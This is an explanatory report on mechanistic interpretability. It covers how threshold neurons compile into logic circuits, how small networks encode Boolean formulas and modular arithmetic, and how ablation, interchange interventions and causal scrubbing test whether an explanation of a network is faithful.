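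A network that distinguishes 0s from 1s classified 98.74% of test images correctly. Its compiled diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, far too many for a person to understand, but a program could answer precise questions about it. For one image of a 0, three white pixels guaranteed that the network would classify it as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels were. The researchers kept those three pixels and changed others to make the image look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

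The diagram also showed that the network ignored some pixels. One block of them, near the middle of the image, fed a part of the second layer that never affected the final output. An input can have a nonzero weight and still have no effect. In a unit with weights of 5, 5 and 1 and a threshold of 5, the third input can never change the result. Checking whether an input matters is easy with three inputs but NP-hard in general.

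Another comparison involved two networks that separate 1s from 2s and differ only in the random values from which training started. A network's robustness is the smallest number of pixel flips that would change its answer, averaged over inputs.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in compiled diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Robustness over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
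| Robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The network with the smaller diagram was much less robust, although two networks are little evidence of whether that is typical. In *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) doubt that an average over all possible images has much practical meaning, and instead measure robustness on samples from the dataset. Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look nothing like digits. The gap between the two networks is smaller on real test images but does not disappear.

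### How the cost grows

The general method of compiling a neuron with n inputs produces a diagram with on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes in the worst case, which is about 1,000 for 20 inputs and more than 10³⁸ for 256. Compiling a neuron is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely.

Whole-number weights can make the diagram much smaller. It then needs only on the order of n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is because, after some inputs have been tested, the remaining neuron is fully described by its new threshold, and whole-number weights allow at most about 2W possible thresholds at each step.

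Shi and colleagues used this method on single neurons with 256 inputs, after rounding the weights. Neurons that separate 0s from 1s were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. But each extra digit makes W about ten times larger, and at five digits the method ran out of memory on all ten neurons they tried. The diagram also describes only the rounded neuron exactly, and the original may give a different output on some inputs.

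Diakonikolas and Servedio (2009) note in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* that we can always find whole-number weights that give the same function without rounding. However, for some functions of n inputs, these weights have to be as large as roughly 2 to the power of n log n, which makes n × W enormous. Abío and colleagues also reproduce a 1994 result that some threshold functions need exponentially large diagrams whichever order we test the inputs in.

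For less extreme neurons, the choice of compiler can clearly affect circuit size. The method of Tang and colleagues gives small diagrams when every possible sum is well away from the threshold, but it must check all 2ⁿ input combinations for each neuron. On ten small digit networks, it produced circuits of 1,595 to 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for the exact method of Shi and colleagues. Circuits made from rounded weights had 37,474 to 57,511 gates. Circuit size therefore depends heavily on the compilation method and is not a reliable measure of the network's complexity.

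*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that most work on encoding such networks symbolically aims to prove properties of a network's behaviour (verification) rather than explain it.

### Tidy weights that mislead

Weights that look like a logical formula don't always compute it. In *Deductron*, Rychlik (2018) built a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps some values in memory. The network had to decode an invented script that shows only the upper halves of the letters X and O. Rychlik wrote an ordinary program to do this, turned its logic into weights by hand, and then used a random search to find other weights that worked. The search allowed only weights of −1, 0 and 1 and whole-number biases from 0 to 5.

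The units in this network fire when the weighted sum plus the bias is zero or less, the reverse of the usual rule. A true input therefore counts against firing if its weight is 1 and towards firing if its weight is −1. Suppose we require every input with weight −1 to be true and every input with weight 1 to be false. If the bias equals the number of −1 weights, the total is the number of inputs that fail this requirement. The unit then fires only when none fail, which makes it an AND gate.

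With other biases, the same units compute other M-of-N rules. A unit fires when the number of conditions that hold is at least its bias plus the number of its weights that equal 1. Applying this to four rows of weights that the search found gives these results, where z₁ to z₃ are memory values and x₁ to x₆ are pixels.

| Weights | Bias | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | NOT z₁ AND NOT z₂ AND z₃ |
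| −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 | z₁ AND z₂ AND NOT z₃ |
| 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 3 | 6 of 4 | Always false |
| 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 4 of 5 | At least four of NOT x₂, x₃, NOT x₄, NOT x₅ and x₆ |

The unit in the third row never fires, because its bias of 3 keeps the total at 2 or above. With a bias of 1, it would compute an AND of four conditions. Rychlik points out that no conjunction (an AND of inputs or their negations) matches the fourth row, so its formula has to join several conjunctions with OR. The fourth row is quite easy to state as a vote, though.

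Even the signs are easy to get wrong. In Rychlik's general lemma, a weight of 1 becomes x and a weight of −1 becomes NOT x, but the network's firing rule requires the opposite.

Rychlik also tried forcing each bias to equal the number of −1s, so that every row would be a conjunction and therefore easier to read. The search for weights in this network then became significantly less successful.

### Inputs and activations between 0 and 1

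A truth table covers only inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, but most modern networks use real-valued inputs and activations. A neuron in such a network can be read as a logic gate only while each of its inputs stays within a stated range for true or false.

Suppose "true" means any value from 1 − ε to 1 and "false" means any value from 0 to ε. For an AND unit with n inputs and weights of 1, the sum is at least n(1 − ε) when all inputs are true, and can be as high as n − 1 + ε when one is false. A threshold can separate these cases only if n(1 − ε) is greater than n − 1 + ε, so ε must be less than 1/(n + 1). This limit is 1/3 for two inputs but 0.01 for 99, so a large AND gate needs inputs very close to 0 or 1.

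The upper limit on "true" is just as important. ReLU activations can be larger than 1, so an AND unit with two inputs and a threshold of 1.5 would fire if one input were 5 and the other 0.

Small errors can also build up from one layer to the next. The AND neuron in *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* has two weights of one third, so its output for two true inputs is 0.67, which has to be rounded up to 1. If two such neurons feed a third without rounding, the final output for four true inputs is (0.67 + 0.67)/3, or about 0.44. This rounds to 0 when the correct output is 1, even though each neuron on its own matches the truth table for AND after rounding.

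With a sigmoid, the overall scale of the weights matters. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by 20 doesn't change a threshold unit's output. But if the voting neuron had a sigmoid, its output would be about 0.61 in the closest case where it should fire and 0.40 in the closest case where it should not. After multiplying by 20, the outputs would be almost exactly 1 and 0. The scaled outputs can serve as true and false in a later layer, while the unscaled ones might work more like degrees of confidence. Trained networks often compute with such graded values, in a kind of soft Boolean logic.

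In one of Rychlik's networks with real-valued weights, the output unit for the letter X has weights of −55.81, 47.05 and 15.44 on three memory values and a bias of 3.42. When the memory values are all 0 or 1, the output is within 0.04 of the formula z₁ AND NOT (z₂ AND z₃). When they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the output is about 0.72, but the formula is not defined for those values.

Replacing the smooth activations with steps removes the ambiguity but changes the network, so the compiled circuit is exact only for the new network. When Tang and colleagues did this to a digit classifier, its accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%, so its answers to at least 0.5% of the test images must have changed.

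*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* leaves the original network unchanged and approximates its neurons with M-of-N rules. It searches for the rule with the lowest score, which is the rule's error plus a penalty for complexity. The search picks the most accurate rule when there is no penalty, and a rule that copies a single input or always gives the same answer when the penalty is large enough.

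## Can learned logic be recovered from the weights alone?

A compiler can translate a threshold unit exactly, but it handles one neuron at a time. If training has spread each logical step over several neurons, the translation reveals little about the logic of the whole network. Adler and colleagues found that training spreads steps this way even for very simple formulas. They also found that in small networks a person can recover the steps from the signs of the weights, without training a second model to interpret the first. They call this approach combinatorial interpretability.

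The theory behind it is feature channel coding, in which each feature has a code, which is a set of neurons. To compute x AND y, a network gives x and y positive weights on the same set of neurons, and each neuron in the set computes the AND independently. The set then acts as a channel that carries the result to the next layer. Codes for different ANDs can share some neurons, but not too many.

### Soft Boolean logic

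Each neuron in a code computes something close to ReLU(x + y − b), where −b is the neuron's bias. If b is 1, this is the exact ReLU form of AND from the start of this report. Trained networks settle on other values, with these effects:

| True inputs | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At 0.5 the neuron also responds a little to a single true input. At 1.5 it doesn't respond to a single true input, but it responds more weakly to two. In all three columns the output is largest when both inputs are true, which Adler and colleagues call soft Boolean logic. The output is better understood as evidence for the AND than as its truth value. The next layer adds up the evidence from all the neurons in the code.

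### Sixteen inputs and eight ANDs

The main example is a network with 16 true-or-false inputs, x₀ to x₁₅, one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of 16 ReLU neurons, and a single output. The researchers also describe it in an article for programmers, Red Hat's *how neural networks might actually think* (2025). They trained the network on this formula, which pairs the variables at random:

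(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR (x₀ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₁₂) OR (x₇ AND x₁₅) OR (x₈ AND x₁₀) OR (x₁ AND x₁₄)

Each AND in the formula is a clause. The training program went through 30,000 random inputs 2,000 times. Each input had two to six variables set to true.

The weights between the inputs and the hidden layer form a grid with one column per input and one row per neuron. In its raw form the grid shows almost nothing, except that neuron 2 hardly takes part. The researchers then moved the two columns of each clause next to each other and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In every remaining row, the two columns of a clause were virtually identical, and the bias was clearly negative, as a soft AND requires. The code for a clause is the set of rows in which its two columns are positive. Three of the eight codes are:

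| Clause | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

If only x₃ and x₁₁ are true, the six neurons in the first row of the table fire and push the output towards true, while the other positively weighted neurons stay at zero.

Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses, including x₃ AND x₁₁ and x₀ AND x₄. It therefore responds about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which are in different clauses, as to x₃ and x₁₁, so its response alone isn't enough to tell which pair forms a clause. The full code distinguishes the two pairs, because x₃ and x₄ together activate only neurons 0 and 4, while x₃ and x₁₁ activate six neurons.

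### What the negatively weighted neurons do

Counting active neurons is not always enough. Suppose that x₃, x₅ and x₉ are true and their partners are false, so the correct answer is false. According to the codes in the table, neurons 0, 8, 10 and 15 each have positive weights from two of the true inputs, and neuron 6 has positive weights from all three. In an idealized version of the network, with weights of 1 inside each code, weights of 0 outside it and b = 1, neurons 0, 8, 10 and 15 would each output 1 and neuron 6 would output 2. The total is 6, the same as for a true clause with a six-neuron code.

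The network also has neurons with a negative weight to the output. Adler and colleagues call these negative witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the answer is false. Their weights on the two variables of a clause tend to have opposite signs. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights on x₃ and x₄, a negative weight on x₁₁ and a positive bias. With illustrative weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, it would output 2.5 for x₃ and x₄ but only 0.5 for x₃ and x₁₁. The weights for the true clause, x₃ and x₁₁, largely cancel, so the neuron strongly lowers the network's output only for the mismatched pair, x₃ and x₄.

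Reading each row as a separate gate would miss how the rows work together in this way. The sign of a neuron's output weight determines how to read its input weights. Two matching columns indicate a clause if the output weight is positive, and two opposite columns indicate one if it is negative.

The formula is a reading of the whole network and describes its output on all 65,536 possible inputs, but the training data came only from the 14,876 inputs with two to six true variables. A separate check is needed to tell whether the network follows the formula on the rest.

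### Recovering the pairs without knowing the formula

Moving the columns of each clause together requires already knowing the clauses. To recover them from the weights, Adler and colleagues compare the sizes of the weights, which match between partner columns. Partners have similar weights in positive rows and opposite weights in negative rows. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every weight, measures how strongly each pair of columns correlates, and pairs the columns that correlate most.

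A made-up network for (p AND q) OR (r AND s) shows why the absolute value helps:

| Neuron | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First positive neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second positive neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative neuron | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The correlation between the columns for p and q is only about 0.2 because their entries in the last row have opposite signs. Without the minus signs, the two columns are identical and the correlation is 1. The columns for p and r still don't match.

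There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 variables into eight pairs, so a random guess would almost never find the right one. The algorithm succeeded more often when the networks were trained on more data. This makes sense if the codes come from learning the general rule, since a network with few examples can fit those examples in less orderly ways.

The algorithm relies on the strong assumption that every variable has exactly one partner, which was true by design. Someone with an unfamiliar network would not know whether to look for pairs, larger groups or no groups at all, and would have no known formula to check the result against.

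### Where the codes run out

Adler and colleagues next used clauses of four variables. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses. Thirty-two variables can fill only eight clauses without overlap, so the clauses in longer formulas must share variables.

In neurons with a positive output weight, the characteristic pattern for a clause is four positive weights (4P). In neurons with a negative output weight, the most common pattern is three negative weights and one positive (3N1P). If the weights in a 3N1P pattern are 1, −1, −1 and −1, a complete clause contributes −2 and keeps the neuron inactive. The first variable alone contributes 1, so the neuron responds when that variable is true and the other three are false.

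Errors began when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. The researchers attribute this to a lack of room, since a grid of a given size can hold only so many 4P patterns before they interfere. The networks contained about as many as would fit. Beyond that limit, they made more mistakes rather than computing the formula by another method.

Another experiment kept the formula at 64 clauses and varied the hidden layer from 4 to 128 neurons. Red Hat reports that the error fell closely in step with the increase in rows carrying each clause's code. The 4P pattern occurred about twice as often as in a random grid in small networks, and almost 1.7 times as often with 128 neurons. The 3N1P pattern occurred 1.16 times as often as in a random grid with 128 neurons. That is much weaker evidence, because four random signs produce a 3N1P pattern a quarter of the time, compared with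 one time in sixteen for 4P.

Adding neurons also adds weights, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) separated them by doubling the number of neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The original network had clear codes for only four of its clauses, while the wider one had them for all. The extra neurons evidently reduced the interference, even though each had fewer connections.

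### Other formulas and mixed inputs

Adler and colleagues extended the method to formulas with negated variables. As in a threshold unit, negating a variable reverses the sign of its weight, and the bias distinguishes AND from OR, but here the bias for OR is close to zero.

Some of the networks learned an equivalent formula instead of the one that produced the training data. When the target was an AND of several ORs, they used De Morgan's law, by which

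(p OR q) AND (r OR s) = NOT [(NOT p AND NOT q) OR (NOT r AND NOT s)]

The networks detected any pair whose variables were both false and switched the output off. Both sides of the equation have the same truth table, but only the right-hand side describes what the neurons do. Adler and colleagues also found codes in a task that loosely mimics computer vision, in which the network must detect four consecutive true inputs.

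In all these cases, the columns of the grid correspond to variables with known meanings. Inside a larger network, a layer receives a mixture of features. To imitate this, the researchers added an embedding, a first layer that mixes the inputs without applying a ReLU. The follow-up by Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, relies on the same set-up. If the embedding is a matrix C₀ and the next layer's weights are W₁, the product

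C₁ = W₁C₀

gives the total weight from each original input to each neuron.

For example, an embedding might turn x and y into x + y and x − y. A neuron with weights of 1 and 0 on these two values adds x and y, so it can compute their AND. Its row in C₁ is 1 and 1, which shows that it uses both inputs, though it seems to use only one if you look at its weights alone. In the networks of Bebchuk and Shavit, neither W₁ nor C₀ had any visible structure, but 4P and 3N1P patterns appeared in C₁.

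The small weights matter too, because each entry in C₁ adds up many entries of W₁. One of their networks was 97.8% accurate. Setting all but the largest quarter of the weights in W₁ to zero destroyed many of the codes and reduced accuracy to 72.5%. The researchers then reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network, keeping the others at zero. Accuracy recovered to 96.3%, but the codes were completely different from the original network's. The codes therefore describe one particular network, and we cannot work them out from the task.

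The embedding can be undone because it is a single known matrix that acts on named inputs. A ReLU layer could not be undone this way, because its effect changes with the input and no single matrix would reverse it. Adler and colleagues did not solve this problem for deeper layers. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their findings to a cancer treatment that works in mice. They know how to understand small networks that compute Boolean formulas, but leave to future research whether the ideas extend further.

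### An adder without logic gates

Weights can form a regular pattern unrelated to logic gates. The programmer Casey Primozic, who wrote *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, trained a network to add two 8-bit binary numbers and drop any overflow, so that 255 + 1 gives 0. Primozic expected something like the adder in a computer chip, which uses a few logic gates for each bit and passes a carry from each bit to the next. That seemed to need at least eight layers, because a carry can travel through all eight bits. But a network with three layers and 422 parameters learned the task perfectly.

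The weights were hard to read at first. Many were close to round values such as 0.5 or −0.25, so Primozic repeatedly rounded those during training and let the network adjust. In the printed result, the fifth neuron has round weights like these on the first six bits of each number and weights of zero on the last two.

| Bit | First number | Second number | Exact doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.027 | −0.027 | −0.031 |
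| 2 | −0.055 | −0.055 | −0.063 |
| 3 | −0.106 | −0.105 | −0.125 |
| 4 | −0.250 | −0.232 | −0.250 |
| 5 | −0.470 | −0.470 | −0.500 |
| 6 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Each weight is roughly twice the one before, just as each binary digit is worth twice the one before. The neuron's weighted sum is therefore approximately proportional to the sum of the two six-bit numbers. Primozic compares this to a digital-to-analogue converter, a circuit that turns the bits of a sound file into a voltage. The network does the addition before applying any activation function, and it doesn't need to carry.

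The network still has to turn the total back into bits. When we count upwards in binary, each digit switches between 0 and 1 at regular intervals, so each digit is a square wave as a function of the total. Primozic had given the first layer a custom activation function, Ameo, shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave. Its neurons' outputs rose and fell smoothly as the total increased, with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combined these waves and pushed them towards −1 and 1, which stand for 0 and 1.

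The column-matching algorithm of Adler and colleagues would give a misleading result here. In the weights that Primozic printed, the absolute values for each bit of the first number are nearly the same as those for the corresponding bit of the second. The algorithm would pair these bits correctly, but a reader who expected an OR of ANDs would then infer eight ANDs that the network does not compute. The signs don't help, because the twelve weights in the table are all negative and their sizes carry the information. An exact logic formula for each output bit would match the network on every input but still describe a chain of carries that the network doesn't have.

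The activation function probably led the network to this solution. Replacing Ameo with a sine in the first layer produced nearly the same mechanism, with weights that were fractions of π. With the more common tanh function in every layer, Primozic could not get a network this small to learn the task. The pattern appeared every time Primozic trained the Ameo version, but he acknowledges in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* that it could be a fluke of the network's architecture or the task.

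### Modular addition as rotation

Waves also appeared in a network that used ordinary ReLUs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. They trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This operation, called modular addition, works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions instead of 12.

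The input does not reveal that the numbers have an order. Each is a separate symbol, like a word in a dictionary. During training, the network gave every number a place on several circles, and it adds two numbers by combining rotations. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For the cosine, this uses the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
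3. The output weights turn these into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.
4. The network adds up these scores over several values of k and gives the highest-scoring c as its answer.

The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five waves counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 in total and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

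The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The combined weights from the hidden neurons to the 113 answers are almost entirely a sum of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each value of k. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's magnitude. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single k. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas, the network's error measure rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five waves seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except the waves slightly improved it.

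The researchers needed the activations on the possible pairs of numbers, as well as the weights, to establish what the hidden neurons compute, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work. The contents of the weights also changed during training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized answers. The rotation mechanism then developed alongside the memorized answers until about pass 9,400, so anyone reading the weights during that period would have found both methods. Training removed most of the memorized part only after that.

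Another network may learn modular addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism.

Modular multiplication seemed to have no such tidy solution, because the same analysis found waves of every frequency in the weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of waves. For a prime p, we can write every number from 1 to p − 1 as a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. If p is 7, we can use powers of 3. Since 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ a remainder of 6, the product of 2 and 6 has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few waves remained, and the network turned out to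 be doing addition on a clock. Other weights that seem to have no pattern may also show one under a different arrangement.

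## How can one test whether a reading is faithful?

The rotation account of modular addition is neat enough to convince people before anyone tests it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness to the process behind a model's output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that an offender will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

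Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. An explanation can also improve its users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Models designed to be readable have to pass the same tests as any other.

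Agreement, which Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity, can test faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way, and the De Morgan example shows that they may not. Researchers therefore combine several indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

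### An XOR network that looks like OR

The XOR network made of an OR unit and an AND unit shows how a wrong reading can still fit the data. Its output unit fires when the OR value minus the AND value is at least 1. Suppose the inputs are two symptoms that never occur together in a researcher's records, so the data contain (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but not (1,1). The researcher concludes that the network computes OR and that the AND unit doesn't matter.

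For a reading R and a network N, the simplest test is

agreement = (number of inputs x with R(x) = N(x)) / (number of inputs tested)

The OR reading scores 3 out of 3. If the researcher adds (1,1), the score falls to 3 out of 4, because OR gives 1 and the network gives 0. No number of extra records of the first three inputs would have revealed this mismatch.

Testing a reading on new examples of the same kind can show that it fits its original examples too closely. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a language model the size of GPT-2 for a task circuit that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. One circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit selected with 512 prompts was right on 255 of 256 new ones. The next circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention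 heads, so it hardly narrowed down which parts of the model matter for the task.

### Removing parts of the network

Ablation tests whether the parts in a reading are sufficient and necessary for the output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar requirements into statistical tests, adds a test of whether a circuit is minimal, and applies the tests to six published circuits.

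The OR reading is wrong because the AND unit also affects the output, yet the reading passes both tests on the three recorded inputs. Setting the OR unit to 0 stops the output unit from ever firing, so the OR unit is necessary. Setting the AND unit to 0 doesn't change the output, so the OR unit is sufficient on these inputs. But the AND unit was already at 0 on all three, so the second test couldn't show whether it matters. Setting the AND unit to 1, the value it takes on (1,1), lowers the sum for (0,1) from 1 to 0 and flips the output.

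The result of an ablation therefore depends on the replacement value. Researchers use four main kinds:

- Zero ablation sets the part to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over the data.
- Resampling ablation gives it the value it takes on another input, chosen at random.
- Adversarial ablation gives it whichever permitted value does the most damage.

The table shows how often the XOR network keeps its original output after each kind of ablation of the AND unit. The adversary may choose 0 or 1 separately for each input.

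| Ablation of the AND unit | Without (1,1) in the data | With all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 75% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% |
| Resampling, on average | 100% | 69% |
| Adversarial | 33% | 25% |

The AND unit's mean over all four inputs is 0.25, a value the unit itself can never produce. If mean ablation fixes the unit at 0.25, the output unit receives at most 0.75 and never fires. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises the general problem. When researchers say that a part is unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, but the rest of the network may still rely on the part's usual range of values. Zero and mean ablation remove that range along with the information, so they can test a slightly different model from the one under study. Resampling keeps the range and removes only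 the connection with the current input.

But resampling can't supply a value that never occurs in the data. If the data lacks (1,1), only the adversary exposes the flaw in the OR reading, and only because we allow the AND unit to be 1. If the two symptoms can't occur together, the AND unit will never be 1, and the reading is accurate wherever the network will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree and for particular regions of input, since an approximation will always fail somewhere. Anyone who reports a test should therefore say which inputs and replacement values it covers.

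### Parts that cancel out

Ablation can also flatter a wrong reading when the removed parts cancel each other. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six parts whose outputs are combined by XOR:

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | Always 0 |

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the network's output is x₂. If we keep only v₁ and set the rest to 0, the output is still right on every input, so this test doesn't reveal that the other parts can affect the output. If we set only v₂ to 0, nothing cancels v₃ and the output becomes x₁ XOR x₂.

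Keeping only v₂ and v₄ also works, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. A researcher could conclude that the network mixes x₁ into its answer and then removes it, and miss that v₁ carries the answer directly. A large network has far more combinations, so a search for the smallest set with the right output may find one whose removed parts happen to cancel. This is one way circuits pruned from sparse language models can misdescribe those models.

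Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter criterion, under which a set of parts is mechanistically faithful if it remains sufficient no matter which other parts we remove. They apply this to pieces of weight matrices in a language model with 67 million parameters, and train the pieces to withstand adversarial ablation. In the six-part example, v₁ alone fails because it is not sufficient when only v₂ is removed. Only sets that contain all of v₁ to v₅ pass.

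The smallest circuit is therefore not always the most faithful, and "smallest" itself has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

- Quasi-minimal: the circuit has at least one part that we cannot remove. The set v₁ to v₅ qualifies.
- Locally minimal: we cannot remove any single part. The set v₁, v₂ and v₃ qualifies, although we can remove v₂ and v₃ together.
- Subset-minimal: we cannot remove any combination of parts. The pair v₂ and v₄ qualifies.
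- Cardinally minimal: no other sufficient circuit has fewer parts. Only v₁ qualifies.

The usual search removes one part at a time and keeps each removal if the remaining circuit still passes the test. Starting from all six parts, it removes only v₆ and then stops, although v₁ alone would pass. Hadad and colleagues proved that this search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a passing circuit can never make it fail. Output tests with fixed replacement values often lack that property, as in this example.

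A part can fail a test of necessity and still be in use, because the model may have a backup route. In the model Somani studied, removing two attention heads that a search had selected for closing quotation marks left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. Another route covered almost all the prompts, so the heads could still have been producing the answers whenever they were present.

### Swapping values between inputs

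Ablation shows whether a part matters, but a reading also gives the part a meaning. An interchange intervention tests that meaning. We run the network on one input, called the base, but set chosen units to the values they take on another input, called the source. We then make the same swap in the reading and compare the outputs:

interchange intervention accuracy = (number of swaps after which R and N give the same output) / (number of swaps tried)

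The test works only if we have stated which units correspond to which variable in the reading, and which activations count as which value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind the test. A reading is an exact causal abstraction of a network if, under such a correspondence, every permitted intervention has the same effect in the reading as in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close a reading comes to this. If the base and source are always the same input, it measures only how often the reading and the network agree on the output.

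A correct reading of the XOR network has two variables, "at least one input is true" and "both inputs are true", which correspond to the OR and AND units. If the base input is (0,1) and the AND unit is set to its value on (1,1), both variables in the reading are true, so the reading's output is 0. The network's output is also 0, because 1 − 1 is below the threshold of 1. The outputs match for all other swaps too.

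The OR reading has only one variable, so we can swap only the OR unit. Without (1,1), all nine base-source pairs match. With all four inputs, 3 of the 16 pairs fail, each with (1,1) as the base, so the score is 81%. That is higher than the reading's 75% agreement on the same inputs, so percentages from different tests are not comparable.

Swaps can also show that a reading is unfaithful even when it matches the network's output on every possible input. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Two of its ReLU neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, a third computes x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their total. For 7 and 3, this gives (4 + 0 + 10)/2 = 7. They simplify the network to a rule that checks which number is larger and copies it.

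The rule correctly predicts the network's output for every input, but not after every swap. Suppose the base is still 7 and 3, but the two difference neurons take their values for 2 and 5, which are 0 and 3. Under the rule, the network should now treat the second number as larger and return 3. It actually returns (0 + 3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, because it adds the size of the difference to the sum and halves the result, rather than copying either number.

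Geiger and colleagues also built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. The reading has one variable for each pair. There are only 81 inputs, so they could check every swap, including more than half a million that take the two variables from different sources, and the reading passed them all. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used this method. They had to find a rotation of the activations before they could match the reading's variables to them.

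With larger models, researchers can try only a sample of the possible swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses interchange interventions to look for simple algorithms in the language model Alpaca. More than one reading can get a perfect score, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues found with small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

### Causal scrubbing

A reading with many steps allows many swaps at once. Causal scrubbing makes as many as the reading permits, working backwards from the output:

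1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. For each part that the reading includes, choose another input on which the corresponding step of the reading has the same value, and use that input to compute the part.
3. Give each part that the reading leaves out its value on a random input.
4. Repeat this for the parts that feed into the included ones, until reaching the network's inputs.
5. Average the network's performance over many such runs and compare it with normal.

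For example, suppose the reading is that one unit encodes whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If the reference input begins with 5, we can replace the unit's activation with its activation on an input that begins with 8. If the reading is right, this should not hurt the network's performance, whatever else differs between the inputs.

Redwood Research scores the result by how much of the network's performance survives:

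performance recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − normal loss)

Loss is the network's error measure. In the first of its two experiments, the baseline was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels.

That experiment used a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. According to the reading, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks the nesting depth. Adding detail about how the first two heads do this gave a score of 88%, and adding detail about the third instead gave 84%. Adding both details gave 72%, because a more specific reading permits more swaps and has more ways to fail.

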